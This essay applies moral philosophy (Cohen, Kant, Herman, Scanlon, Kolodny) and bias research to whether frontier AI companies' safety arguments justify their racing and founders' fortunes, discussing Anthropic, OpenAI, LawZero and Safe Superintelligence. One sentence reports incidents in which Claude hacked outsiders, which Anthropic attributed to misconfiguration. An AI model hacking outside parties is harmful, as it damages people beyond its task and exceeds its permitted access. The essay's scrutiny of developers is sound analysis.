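If the leaders of all the frontier developers spoke to the public together, they would have to say, "If one of us doesn't build it, another of us will." As a group they make that true, so the public could ask why they don't all slow down. Each leader might honestly answer, "I would if the others would." That is a good answer if it is sincere, which outsiders can partly check by looking at whether the company supports rules that would bind it as well as its rivals, and whether it has said on what terms it would stop. Even a sincere agreement among these companies might not be enough, since it would not bind a government or a company that stayed out.

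The claim that the others are worse also needs checking. Suppose three developers, Ash, Birch and Cedar, are ranked from most to least careful. If Ash withdrew, a less careful developer would lead, but if Cedar withdrew, the new leader would be more careful. Cedar's leaders may be just as convinced as Ash's that the world needs them in front, so the public learns very little about which developer is right from hearing all three say it.

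Even the most careful developer can raise the risk of catastrophe by joining a race. Suppose that Cedar alone would run a 6% risk of causing a catastrophe. Ash then enters, and the competition makes Cedar hurry. The risk is now 9% if Cedar leads and 4% if Ash leads, so if each is equally likely to lead, the overall risk is 6.5%. Ash can truthfully say that a more dangerous developer would lead in its place, but the public was safer before Ash entered. Once both are racing, though, Ash may be right to stay, because Cedar might not slow down again if Ash left. A developer therefore needs separate arguments for entering the race and for staying in it.

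The number of competitors also matters. In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2025) points out that if one company holds back a harmful but profitable product, another "may fill the gap". He counts this as a reason to have only one leading company or very few, though he takes no final view on the number. A company with no close rivals could no longer use competition as an excuse, but the public would depend heavily on its good judgment.

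### How much self-interest is reasonable

Cohen's test allows some self-interest, so it is less demanding than it may seem. He thinks that only "an extreme moral rigorist" would deny people the right to pursue their own interests to some reasonable extent, even when others would benefit if they did not. He follows Scheffler in calling this a personal prerogative. But he thinks the prerogative is modest, and unlikely to justify the gap between rich and poor in the Britain of his day.

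Estlund (1998), in *Liberalism, Equality, and Fraternity in Cohen's Critique of Rawls*, argues that if Cohen lets people favour themselves to some extent, he must also let them favour those they love, meet moral duties that outweigh helping the worst off, and pursue moral aims that do not outweigh it. He imagines two brothers who share their family home. Paul earns $30,000 a year from a small restaurant and enjoys the work, while Peter runs the household and finds it a burden. Paul would like to be a doctor in a poor area and would be content with about the same income. But he thinks it would be unfair to follow his own dream while Peter gives up his hope of being a musician, so he will become a doctor only for $100,000, which would let both brothers pursue their dreams. Paul's demand creates an inequality, but it is hardly selfish.

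Many employees of AI companies could give reasons like Paul's. They might have children to put through college or a parent who needs care, and that should not count against them under Cohen's test. Founders could say that they want the money for good causes, which is Estlund's last category. But a founder's $20 billion is 200,000 times what Paul asks for, and Estlund accepts that a decent concern for others limits how far people may pursue their own ends, though he admits that it is hard to say where the limit lies.

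A prerogative would not rescue the developers' argument in any case, because it only permits people to act on personal reasons. It can mean that a researcher does nothing wrong by turning down a badly paid job at a careful company, but it cannot make the researcher's pay an impersonal reason for the company's power. Founders might reasonably use the prerogative to negotiate their pay before they take charge, but Kolodny's Duty to Execute would forbid them to trade away the public's safety for pay afterwards.

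Some followers of Rawls answer instead that justice is about institutions, not each person's bargaining. Laws and taxes should be set up so that the worst off do as well as possible, and within those rules people may earn what they can. On this view, anyone who objects to the founders' billions should direct the objection to the legislators who write the tax code. Cohen replies that Rawls also expects the citizens of a just society to act on its principles "in the course of their daily lives", which they can hardly do while charging as much as they can get. He therefore thinks that Rawls should allow only inequalities that would be necessary whatever people's intentions were. Estlund takes a middle position, accepting that concern for the worst off should affect people's choices in the market but denying that it must always override their other concerns.

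The institutional answer is more convincing for doctors than for AI developers, because it relies on institutions that are already fair and can correct the results of private bargaining, and the law on frontier AI is new and incomplete. A founder who gives this answer also changes the subject from whether the fortune makes people safer to whether the rules permit it.

The public may still have good reason to pay. Cohen says parents should usually pay the kidnapper, and that it would be reckless to abolish incentives if talented people really will not work without them. He says he would have joined the Bolshevik Nikolai Bukharin in telling Russia's richer peasants to enrich themselves, without calling the result just. He describes such policies as damage limitation. If careful AI developers cannot keep up without large returns, the public likewise has good reason to tolerate those returns,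 and equally good reason to look for a developer that can do without them.

### Other ways to pay for careful AI

The closest thing to such a developer may be LawZero, a nonprofit in Montreal that the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio launched on 3 June 2025. LawZero (2025) promised to prioritise "safety over commercial imperatives". It began with 15 staff and $30 million, enough for about 18 months, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio launches nonprofit LawZero AI lab* (2025). Its main project, Scientist AI, is a system meant to make predictions without having goals of its own. It could estimate the chance that another AI's next action will do harm, and block the action if that chance is too high. In July 2026 LawZero published a mathematical framework for showing that such a system would be safe, and announced it in *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026).

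LawZero has since raised much more money without offering anyone a return. In February 2026, Canada and Germany named its work as a possible area of cooperation (Government of Canada, *Canada and Germany sign AI joint declaration and launch Sovereign Technology Alliance*, 2026). On 16 September, LawZero (2026) announced that the two governments would provide it with up to C$300 million. It plans to use the money for an office in Berlin and its own computing infrastructure in Canada (BetaKit, *Yoshua Bengio’s LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany*, 2026).

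This is good evidence that serious safety research does not depend on large returns. It is much weaker evidence about frontier developers, because LawZero is building a safeguard for other companies' AI agents, not a rival to Claude. The whole commitment is also less than 1% of the roughly $79 billion Anthropic raised for itself in its November offering. LawZero chose to be a nonprofit partly to protect its research from governments as well as markets, but two governments have now promised it several times what it had raised from donors.

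Safe Superintelligence has had far more capital. Ilya Sutskever, one of the OpenAI founders who wrote to Musk in 2017, started the company with two colleagues in June 2024 to build a safe superintelligence and nothing else. At the end of July 2026 it still had no revenue and no plans to sell AI products soon, according to 智东西's *Ilya获黄仁勋重金押注！10倍算力供给，50亿美金投资在路上了？* (2026), a Chinese news report. It had nonetheless raised about $7 billion. The chipmaker Nvidia then agreed to invest a reported $5 billion, which would increase the company's computing power tenfold within a year. By late August the company was reportedly close to showing a product (Globes, *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model*, 2026).

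Safe Superintelligence shows that a developer can go at least two years without selling anything, which spares it some of the pressure to release models early. But its investors include venture capital firms such as Sequoia, which presumably expect to profit in the end. The company's valuation rose from $5 billion in September 2024 to about $30 billion in 2025. It also keeps its research secret, so outsiders can't tell how careful it is or how close it is to the frontier.

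Public projects have barely been tried. Bostrom wrote in 2025 that no international organisation was running a frontier AI project, and nor, as far as was publicly known, was any national government. Proposals include an American project modelled on the Manhattan Project and a "CERN for AI", named after the European physics laboratory. Bostrom expects that an international project would be slow, and hard to secure with staff from nearly 200 countries. He also doubts that the people who now hold power and money would support it. Bostrom has to plan around their lack of support, but they would fail Cohen's test if they gave it to the public as the reason no such project exists, because withholding support is their own choice.

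Bostrom's own proposal, open global investment, keeps profit-seeking companies in charge. One or more corporations would develop AGI under a government's safety rules, and people, funds and foreign governments around the world could buy shares. He has three main reasons. Property law is old and well tested, unlike a new international body. Wide ownership would give powerful people and rival states a reason to protect the company rather than seize it or race against it. Countries could also adopt the model quickly because it is, in his words, "basically the status quo". He offers the proposal tentatively, as an option to compare with others.

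Bostrom also argues that his model would be fairer than an American state project, as measured by the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if everyone owns the same amount and 1 if one person owns everything. He estimates a coefficient of 0.90 to 0.92 for share ownership worldwide, and 0.96 for a project in which every American had an equal stake and nobody else had any. Both figures are close to the maximum, whereas an international project with an equal stake for everyone on Earth would score 0. Bostrom accepts that more inclusive arrangements than his are conceivable but doubts that anyone could set them up in time.

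Anthropic's public offering has brought the world a little closer to Bostrom's model, because many more people can now own part of a frontier developer. These shareholders get a share of its profits, but the founders' controlling vote leaves them little say in how it is run. Bostrom would ideally spread both profits and control. His argument also supports investors' returns much more strongly than founders' fortunes. He wants many people to have a stake so that they will leave the company alone, and one person's $20 billion stake does not serve that purpose. He would let founders hold shares with extra votes, but none of his three reasons requires those shares to make them rich.

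## Mixed motives: money, prestige and the wish for control

A founder may want to make money, protect the public, be admired, and be the one who decides. As long as the careful choice serves all of these wishes, outsiders can't tell which matters most, and the founder may not know either.

A motive could affect whether an act is permissible, whether the person deserves credit for it, and whether others can trust that person next time. It is therefore too quick to treat evidence of a selfish motive as defeating the safety case, as critics sometimes do, or to reply that motives don't matter if the company behaves well, as defenders sometimes do.

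### Kant's shopkeeper

In the *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), Immanuel Kant describes a shopkeeper who charges everyone the same price, so that even a child can safely buy from him. The shopkeeper does nothing wrong, but Kant thinks his honesty has no moral worth because he is honest only for the sake of trade. His customers also have reason to be wary, since he might well cheat them if it paid.

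Kant's shopkeeper has only one motive, but a real shopkeeper might care about both honesty and profit. If either would be enough to keep his prices fair, philosophers call his fair pricing overdetermined. In *On the Value of Acting from the Motive of Duty* (1981), Barbara Herman asks whether he deserves credit if his sense of duty alone would have been enough. If duty only has to be enough on an ordinary day, he may still be honest by luck, because he might have given in on a day when cheating paid well. If duty has to be strong enough to overcome every possible temptation, hardly anyone deserves credit.

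Herman answers that people can have a motive without acting on it, so credit depends on which motive they act on. She also thinks that duty can limit other motives. A shopkeeper can open his shop to make money and still refuse to cheat for profit. This is probably the most attractive picture of a frontier developer. Its leaders pursue money and influence only as far as safety allows, and the public can trust them as long as that limit holds.

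In *Moral Dimensions* (2008), T. M. Scanlon argues that motives seldom determine whether an act is permissible. An executive deciding whether to release a model should ask how the release would affect people, not what her motives are. If the release is safe, she may go ahead even if she is thinking only of her bonus. Scanlon allows for exceptions, such as when someone wins another person's cooperation by misleading them about his intentions. He also believes that motives predict conduct, since an executive who thinks only of her bonus will probably make a dangerous decision eventually. And they affect what her act means to other people, and so whether they have reason to blame her.

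### Whether a motive can wrong someone

Kolodny gives motives a larger role when people hold power over others. The Duty to Exclude concerns the official's "subjective psychology" (*Is there an Objection to Workplace Hierarchy?*). A chief executive who picks one of two equally safe release dates for private gain therefore wrongs people by the motive itself.

Someone who agrees with Scanlon could try to explain Kolodny's cases without appealing to motive. The boss in Car Wash makes a threat and Grafton takes a payment, and people can condemn both acts whatever the motives. But the chief executive may not do anything of that kind. Suppose they have no plan to sell their shares and simply enjoy the thought of being richer. The only thing left to condemn is a choice between two permissible dates. Scanlon's view suggests that the executive reasoned badly but did nothing wrong, and many people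 would probably agree. Those who still object are likely to be thinking of the executive's power, since nobody would mind if a friend chose the date of a party for an equally selfish reason.

A duty about motives can also make sense, odd as it may seem, because people can choose how to reach a decision even though they can't choose their motives at will. The executive could toss a coin, or leave the date to a colleague who owns no shares. People can also commit themselves in advance. Someone who appears to work for Anthropic describes doing this in a comment under the online post *These investors were Dustin Moskovitz, Jaan Tallinn and Sam Bankman-Fried*. The commenter wrote down personal commitments, some of them before joining, and says they would quit if the company crossed certain lines. They resolved not to count their pay, or even the donations they had pledged, as a reason to stay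 or keep quiet. This resembles a private version of the Duty to Exclude. But the commenter was not comfortable giving the full list, so outsiders can't check whether Anthropic has crossed any of the lines.

### Three questions to ask about a developer

In the earlier example, a developer held back a risky model for three months, and its share price then rose. Three changes to the example help to separate the motives of its chief executive, Rowan.

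- **Take the gain away.** Suppose Rowan owned no shares and nobody would ever hear about the delay. If Rowan would still hold the model back, concern for safety was enough by itself, and Rowan deserves more credit than Kant's shopkeeper.
- **Make safety costly.** Suppose the delay would halve the share price and let a rival overtake the company. Rowan's choice would show whether safety really limits the other motives, which is what the public most needs to know before trusting Rowan with the next decision.
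- **Take the safety reason away.** Suppose Rowan learned that a rival would handle the technology more carefully. If Rowan would still want to lead, the wish to lead does not depend on the reason Rowan gives the public for it.

Good answers to one question don't guarantee good answers to the others. Suppose Rowan needs 5 units of motivation to order the delay, and gets 6 from concern for safety and 8 from the desire for money. Either motive alone would be enough. But if money favoured releasing the model, the desire for money would outweigh the concern for safety, and Rowan would release it. Motives don't come in units, but the example shows how someone can care sincerely about safety, and enough to act on it, without being trustworthy when a lot of money favours the opposite choice.

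Outsiders have some evidence about what AI developers would do for no gain. OpenAI began as a nonprofit, in which nobody can own shares, so at least some of its founders were willing to do the early work without the prospect of a fortune. They could still expect influence and admiration if the work succeeded.

In its 2018 charter, OpenAI committed to stop competing with, and start helping, any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI first. Such a project would remove OpenAI's safety reason for racing to build AGI itself. Leaders who would keep that promise want AGI to go well whoever builds it. But OpenAI decides for itself whether a rival qualifies, and its leaders have little incentive to find one that does.

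Public shareholders make such a promise harder to keep. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) says that Anthropic prepared for its share offering by boasting of a potential market of $30 trillion. People who buy shares hoping for a piece of that market would want Anthropic to lead even if its lead made nobody safer. If the founders came to believe a rival was more careful, they would have to explain to those shareholders why the company should step aside.

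### Promises to pause

The best public evidence is about whether developers would give up a lot for safety, because several of them wrote down in advance when they would stop. Anthropic adopted its first Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that the company committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes Anthropic's acceptance that it might have to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models". This was the kind of limit Herman describes, since Anthropic could grow as fast as it liked provided that its safeguards kept up.

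The policy did change what Anthropic did. In May 2025 the company activated its third level of safeguards, which are mainly meant to stop people from using its models to make chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic (2026) later reported that it could do this alone and at reasonable cost. But in May 2025 it also narrowed the security standard for that level so that it no longer covered sophisticated insiders. It said that so few employees could steal a model that they hardly affected the risk.

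Other developers attached conditions to their policies in 2025. Google DeepMind wrote in its February framework that its adoption of the safeguards might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones. In April OpenAI reserved the right to adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It promised to acknowledge any change publicly and to keep its own safeguards stronger than the rival's.

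Anthropic removed its pause commitment on 24 February 2026. *The Trillion-Dollar Pause* points out that the company raised $30 billion at a valuation of $380 billion in the same month. Anthropic gave three reasons for the removal. It said that tests often could not show whether a model had crossed a danger threshold, which made it hard to persuade others to act. It also said that the political climate had turned against regulation, and that some of the safeguards for more capable models might be impossible for one company to achieve. It cited a report by the research organisation RAND, which found that security against the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies.

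The timing counts against Anthropic, which dropped the commitment before it became hard to keep. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the version in force since July, the company accepts that the situation it fears, in which a careful developer stops and careless ones carry on, "has not yet arisen". But it could have kept the commitment in name by writing easy requirements for the higher levels, and it said publicly that it had chosen not to.

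In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, an Anthropic employee writing in a personal capacity offers another defence, which is that the policy always allowed for revision and warned from the start that Anthropic might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. This is a fair answer to the charge that Anthropic broke a promise. It also means the promise was never strong evidence that Anthropic would stop when doing so would badly hurt its own interests, although the employee admits that people could easily get that impression.

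Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations. If it is about to build what it calls a highly capable model and has clear evidence that no competitor soon will, it will wait until it can argue strongly that it has contained the risk of catastrophe, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If all its competitors with such models can make that argument, it will wait until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs. Delay would put Anthropic at the least disadvantage in these situations, because its rivals are either far behind or taking the same care. If careless rivals are close behind, it says only that it would "strongly consider" pausing.

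The promises also apply only to a later stage of the technology, when models are highly capable. A model meets that threshold if it could replace all of Anthropic's researchers at a competitive cost, or if AI's contribution to research has probably doubled the pace of progress. In July 2026 Anthropic clarified that AI tools would not meet the threshold if they only kept progress steady when it would otherwise have slowed dramatically.

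These terms would suit a company that cared only about money, as well as one that cared only about safety and believed that stopping alone does no good. Anthropic repeated that argument in a June 2026 paper, but added that it was willing to slow down or pause if other leading companies and governments agreed to the same conditions, according to Wealth Professional's *Why would an AI company headed for an IPO*. Either motive could explain its policy, as with the shopkeeper's honesty, so outsiders can learn little about its motives from the policy alone.

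Much depends on whether a pause by one company would reduce the risk. Nolan reports that Amodei has put the chance that AI destroys humanity at between 10% and 25%. With about 8 billion people alive, lowering that chance by one percentage point would save 80 million lives on average. Someone who believed a pause would achieve this could hardly refuse to pause just to protect a $20 billion fortune. If Amodei is sincere about the danger, either he doubts that a pause by his company alone would help, or his stake has affected his judgement without his noticing. The second possibility is hard to rule out from the outside.

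### When safety and profit disagree

Cases where safety and profit conflict are more informative. Anthropic's clearest case is its refusal to let the US government use its models for every lawful purpose, which would have included mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. In February 2026, President Trump responded by announcing that he had ordered all federal agencies to stop using the company's technology, and the Department of War declared the company a national security risk. Anthropic told investors that the dispute could do it "significant reputational harm" however the courts ruled, and that customers might delay purchases or go elsewhere. Its leaders evidently accept some large losses on principle. But the dispute was about how a customer could use Anthropic's models, so it is weaker evidence of whether they would stop building more powerful ones.

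In spring 2026 Anthropic also declined to release its Mythos model to the public because it was too good at finding software vulnerabilities. Withholding a finished product presumably costs a company sales. Sceptics quoted in Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced* suspected a business strategy, partly because the company's call for a coordinated pause came only days after it confidentially filed to sell shares. Anthropic could have had both safety and commercial motives, since withholding a model can protect the public and also advertise how powerful the company's models are.

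Support for rules that would bind every developer is better evidence. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September 2026, Amodei (2026) wrote that developers must improve AI's capabilities more slowly. He said that Anthropic had tried to put "prudence over profit" but that even more prudence was now necessary. In November, he proposed principles for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. As Mowshowitz (2026) sets out in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, they include outside testing, evaluators with the same sort of access as employees, and a limit on how fast AI systems may improve themselves. *What could be more topical on the EAF*, a critique addressed to Anthropic's staff, accuses the company of consistently opposing regulation that would slow everyone down. If that was true when the critic wrote it, Amodei has since changed his position in a way that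 could cost him money.

Karpf, who has long analysed technology executives' manifestos, welcomes Amodei's point that commercial incentives can make AI more dangerous. But he argues that even if Amodei's concern is genuine, nobody should entrust him with so much power. Karpf notes that Anthropic was winning the AI race when Amodei, its chief executive, called for slowing it down. A slowdown can favour whichever company is ahead, so Amodei's support for one would be more impressive if Anthropic were behind.

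The share prospectus is useful because it is written for investors. A company has reason to stress its caution to the public and its growth to investors, who can sue if it misleads them. Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as ruling out a slowdown by Anthropic alone, but notes that the company will still accept embedded evaluators whatever its rivals do. He also thinks the filing plays down both the danger and the company's willingness to pay for safety. If he is right about the company's willingness, Anthropic is more careful than it tells its shareholders, and some of them may be surprised when it acts on that.

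Investors could find out more by asking what a delay would cost. Sharma (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing raises a costly question*, suggests that a company's finance chief should model a 90-day delay before the board approves a launch, to learn whether using the safeguard would cause a financial crisis. Anthropic could probably survive a 90-day delay. By Mowshowitz's figures, it had $131 billion on hand before the offering and revenue of $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026. Losing a whole quarter's revenue would therefore use up about an eighth of the money it had on hand. A long pause would be much harder, because the company has also committed to roughly $800 billion of computing power.

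Sharma also asks who could insist on the delay. Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, the staff member in charge of the policy, make the final judgement on whether the company's risk assessments and release plans are adequate. If the case for going ahead relies heavily on the risks that other developers' systems already pose, the board and the company's trust, which is made up of outsiders, must also approve it. An extra check is sensible here because this is where the company's argument about rivals best fits its commercial interest.

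### Who would control OpenAI

Outsiders rarely see what founders write in private about their motives, but Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI made some of it public. By 2017 the founders had decided they needed a for-profit arm to raise money and attract researchers. According to Michigan Public's *Jury dismisses all claims in Elon Musk's lawsuit* (2026), Musk wanted control of the for-profit arm and the others disagreed.

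The email in which Brockman and Sutskever warned against an AGI dictatorship was part of this dispute. They told Musk that he had denied wanting to control the final AGI, but that the negotiations had shown how important absolute control was to him. He had said he needed to be chief executive so that everyone would know he was in charge, although he also said he hated the job. In the same email, they asked Sam Altman, a fellow founder and now OpenAI's chief executive, why the title of chief executive mattered so much to him and whether AGI was truly his primary motivation. Musk replied that he had had enough and would stop funding OpenAI until the others firmly committed to staying.

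Brockman and Sutskever's complaints here were about who would have power and who would be seen to have it, not about money. They also noticed that both men's explanations did not quite fit their behaviour. They proposed avoiding any structure that would let one person become a dictator, which they could do without having to prove anyone's motive.

At the trial in spring 2026, Musk accused Altman and Brockman of taking the $38 million he had donated to a nonprofit and using it to build a company worth $800 billion. Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* (2026) reports that Musk's lawyer questioned Brockman about a journal he had kept in OpenAI's early days. In one entry, Brockman wrote that it would be "morally bankrupt" to start a for-profit and cut Musk out. In another, from 2017, he asked himself what would take him to $1 billion.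 By the time of the trial, his stake in OpenAI was reportedly worth about $30 billion.

Musk's side said Brockman's journal showed that he knew the plan was wrong and went ahead for the money. But Altman and Brockman testified that Musk had demanded control and that, when they refused, he stopped funding OpenAI, tried to fold it into Tesla, and eventually abandoned it. OpenAI's lawyers added that Musk had himself supported creating a for-profit. If the defence is right, nobody cut Musk out, and Brockman did not do what he had condemned in his journal.

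A private journal is better evidence of motive than a public mission statement, because its author has no audience to impress. But Herman's distinction between having a motive and acting on it applies here too. Brockman's journal shows that he wanted to be rich, in the entry about $1 billion, and that he worried about treating Musk badly, in the entry about moral bankruptcy, but not which motive he acted on. His stake turned out to be thirty times as large as the fortune he had wondered about, so most of it can't have been needed as an incentive.

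The journal bears more on whether to trust Brockman than on whether he and Altman wronged anyone. Whether they broke a charitable trust depends on what they had promised and what they did with the donations, not on what Brockman hoped to earn. The jury found that Musk had sued too late and did not decide whether they had broken one.

Musk has motives of his own. He launched a competing AI company, xAI, about a year and a half before he sued, and OpenAI's lawyers called the suit an attempt to sabotage a competitor. He sought up to $150 billion for OpenAI's nonprofit foundation, not for himself. But he also asked the court to remove Altman and Brockman and to dismantle the for-profit company, which would have helped xAI a great deal. His account of events therefore calls for as much caution as his opponents'. The journal entries are still genuine, though, and Musk's reasons for wanting the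 jury to see them don't change their value as evidence.

### Esteem as a reward and as a check

Giving away a fortune would not remove the rewards that Brockman and Sutskever worried about. Altman told the US Senate in 2023 that he had no equity in OpenAI and did the job because he loved it, but few people would conclude that he gained nothing from leading the company. Philanthropy can even increase a founder's prestige, because the public admires donors. Rowan would have nothing to gain only if we imagine him getting no money, no admiration and no say in what happens next.

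Kolodny counts regard, along with power and authority, among the things that can place one person beneath another. By regard he means favourable responses such as respect, courtesy and a willingness to serve someone's interests. He thinks earned esteem is usually unobjectionable. Hardly anyone feels demeaned because others admire a surgeon's skill, but it would be different if officials gave her interests more weight than other people's, or deferred to her on subjects she knew nothing about. AI founders may well receive some such regard. Much of the admiration for them is also for being careful, and they have earned that admiration only if they are careful.

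The desire for esteem can also do good. In *The Economy of Esteem* (2004), the economist Geoffrey Brennan and the republican philosopher Philip Pettit argue that it can discipline people whom the law cannot easily control. Esteem can't simply be bought, so people who want it have to behave in ways that others admire, or at least seem to. Brennan and Pettit call this an "intangible hand", after Adam Smith's invisible hand. It takes little effort to maintain, because the public enforces the standard just by watching and forming opinions. It might even influence founders who are so rich that another billion would not matter to them.

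Anthropic now relies partly on this mechanism. It has replaced its pause commitment with nonbinding public safety goals, and promises to grade its own progress towards them in public. It also publishes risk reports on its models every three to six months and shows the unredacted versions to at least 200 employees. In some cases it must let outside experts review a report and publish their disagreements. A company that wants to protect its reputation has reason to do well on all of these.

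However, the wish for esteem only restrains developers when people can see their conduct and judge it correctly. Anthropic's employees can see much more than the public, and *What could be more topical on the EAF* argues that the company is under strong pressure to appear to share their values because it wants to retain its staff. The critic still finds it "very unclear" what its leaders would do when it mattered most. Audiences also admire different things, so delaying a model may impress safety researchers while investors and customers may think better of a developer that ships first.

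Brennan and Pettit point out that people tend to lose esteem when others see them chasing it. Developers who want a reputation for caution therefore have reason to hide how much they want one, which makes their motives harder to identify.

### Why doing some good can look worse than doing none

People may judge mixed motives more harshly than plain selfishness. *Tainted Altruism*, a 2014 paper by the psychologists George Newman and Daylian Cain, reports evidence of this from four experiments. In one, participants read about a man who volunteered at a woman's workplace to win her affection. Some read that she worked at a homeless shelter, and others that she worked at a coffee shop. Those who read about the shelter rated the man as less moral, even though he had helped homeless people rather than a coffee shop. But participants who read both stories recognised that volunteering at the shelter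 was better than doing no good at all.

Newman and Cain argue that people compare each man with a different alternative. When they read about the shelter, they imagine someone who volunteers there out of kindness, and the man falls short. When they read about the coffee shop, it doesn't occur to them that he could have been doing charity work. The researchers found a similar effect with the clothing company Gap, which gave half the profits from a range of products to charity and kept the rest. People judged the company more favourably when reminded that it could have given nothing.

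The reaction is mistaken as a judgement about which man did more good, and the participants who saw both stories corrected it themselves. It makes more sense as a judgement about honesty. Volunteering at a shelter usually suggests that someone cares about homeless people, so the man who volunteered there gives a false impression of himself, while working at a coffee shop doesn't create that impression. This resembles the exception Scanlon allows for people who win cooperation by misleading others about what they intend.

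An AI developer that says it leads for everyone's sake asks the public to trust its motives, so people can reasonably hold evidence of greed against it more than against a rival that openly wants only profit and asks for no such trust. But it would be a serious mistake for them to prefer the rival if it took fewer precautions, because they would be safer with the more careful developer even if it were hypocritical.

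The reminder that worked for Gap would be a poor defence for an AI developer, though. Gap had no duty to give its profits to charity, so every dollar it gave was more than it owed. A company that builds something it believes could kill a great many people owes those people precautions, so it can't fairly ask them to compare it with a company that takes none.

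## How gain biases judgments about risk

A developer's leaders could fully believe the safety justification and still be wrong because they stand to gain from it. Psychologists call this motivated reasoning, which means weighing evidence in a way that favours the conclusion one wants, usually without noticing. It differs from hypocrisy and lying because the person believes what they say, and from acting on mixed motives because the wish for money or influence changes what the person thinks is true as well as what they choose to do.

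In *The Case for Motivated Reasoning* (1990), the psychologist Ziva Kunda argued that people reach the conclusion they want only if they can find reasons that seem good enough to persuade a neutral observer. Clear evidence therefore leaves little room for bias, and hardly anyone believes that a losing lottery ticket has won. People who open a restaurant can easily overrate its chances because the evidence is less clear.

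The safety justification depends on judgments that are more like the restaurant owner's: how dangerous powerful AI is, how careful the developer is, and how much worse its rivals would be. Nobody can run the AI race twice with different leaders to check these judgments. The people who make them inside a developer also profit if they conclude that their company should lead.

Suppose a safety team tests a new model a hundred times and gets three alarming results. The team checks those three closely, finds that two came from faults in the test, and discards those two. Both corrections are legitimate, but if the team had checked the other 97 results as closely, it might also have found passes caused by faults in the test. The team can therefore end up with too favourable a view of the model's safety without anyone being dishonest.

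### Litigants who know which side they are on

In *Biased Judgments of Fairness in Bargaining* (1995), Linda Babcock, George Loewenstein and colleagues isolated the effect by varying when people learned what they stood to gain. They gave pairs of students 27 pages of documents from a real lawsuit, in which an injured motorcyclist had sued a driver for $100,000. One student played the motorcyclist and the other the driver, and they had half an hour to agree on a settlement. If they failed, the judge's decision set the payment and both sides paid costs. Before negotiating, each student privately guessed what the judge had awarded, with a bonus for a close guess.

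In pairs that learned their roles before reading the documents, the motorcyclists expected the judge to award about $18,600 more than the drivers did, and 28% of the pairs failed to settle. In pairs that learned their roles after reading, the gap was only about $6,900, and 6% failed to settle. Both groups had the same documents and incentives by the time they guessed, so most of the bias must have arisen while they were reading. Very little money was at stake, since every $10,000 in the case was worth one real dollar and the larger gap came to less than two dollars.

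A follow-up, *Creating Convergence* (Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff, 1998), found a similar gap of about $21,800 among students who knew their roles from the start, and 35% of the pairs failed to settle. When the researchers asked students to list the weaknesses in their own side's case before negotiating, the gap shrank to about $4,700 and 4% failed to settle. Warning people about the bias helped much less. *Explaining Bargaining Impasse* (Babcock and Loewenstein, 1997) reports that students who had read about it expected their opponents to be biased but did not change their own predictions.

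The same review describes a study of teachers' unions and school boards in Pennsylvania, which had real money at stake. The two sides often argued about pay by pointing to similar districts nearby. When researchers asked each side which districts were comparable, the average salary in the districts the unions listed was $711 higher than in those the boards listed. A district where the two averages differed by $1,000 was about 49% more likely to have a strike than one where they were the same.

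Gain can also bias judgments about an AI developer's record. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes an October exchange between Amodei and Nathan Calvin, an advocate for AI regulation. Calvin listed nine things Anthropic had done that were hard to reconcile with its stated concern for safety. They included deals for $500 billion of computing power and a letter telling Congress that incidents in which Claude hacked outsiders were due to a misconfiguration and were not evidence of misaligned goals. Anthropic later retreated from the letter. Amodei accepted some of the criticism but listed sacrifices the company had made for safety, such as supporting California's AI safety law, and said they "far outweigh" Calvin's examples. He may well be right, but his confidence is weak evidence because he chose which sacrifices to list and judged for himself how much they mattered.

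### Advisers who profit from one answer

Litigants openly argue for themselves, but a developer that invokes the safety justification is more like an adviser, telling the public what is good for it. In *Bribing the Self* (2020), Uri Gneezy, Silvia Saccardo and colleagues paid advisers a commission for recommending one of two investments to a client. Some advisers knew about the commission before they looked at the investments, while others learned of it only after privately judging which was better. Those who knew from the start were more likely to recommend the investment that paid them. The others could have earned the same commission, but those who had judged the other investment better would have had to contradict themselves.

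Saccardo and Marta Serra-Garcia then tested whether people want this protection. In *Enabling or Limiting Cognitive Flexibility?* (2023), which reports experiments with more than 9,000 participants, they asked advisers which they would rather see first. About 30% preferred the order that makes it harder to distort one's beliefs, while more than 40% preferred the order that makes it easier, even if they had to pay for it. The researchers then gave some advisers the order they wanted and others the opposite. The order that limits self-deception improved the advice only of people who had wanted it, so a company may gain little by imposing such a procedure on executives who don't want it.

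The leaders of an AI company already know they own part of it, so they can't judge its risks before learning of their stake. The closest alternative is to decide, before running tests, which results would stop a release, and to let people without shares interpret those results. Anthropic's original promise to pause took the first of these steps, because it committed the company to conditions written in advance.

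Another possible remedy is disclosure. Anthropic's share prospectus showed how much the founders owned, so people could in principle allow for their stake. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005), in *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, tested disclosure with jars of coins. One student saw each jar briefly from a distance and guessed its value, with help from an adviser who had examined it up close. Advisers whose pay depended on the accuracy of the guess suggested about $16 on average. Advisers who earned more from high guesses suggested about $20 when this conflict of interest was not disclosed to the guesser, and about $24 when it was.

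The students who knew about the conflict made some allowance for it, but too little. Their average guess was about $18, compared with $17 among students who didn't know. Cain and colleagues suggest that advisers who disclose a conflict exaggerate because they expect others to discount their advice, and because they feel that fair warning entitles them to. *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2011) reports evidence for both explanations from later experiments, and also that people discounted biased advice better when they saw unbiased advice next to it.

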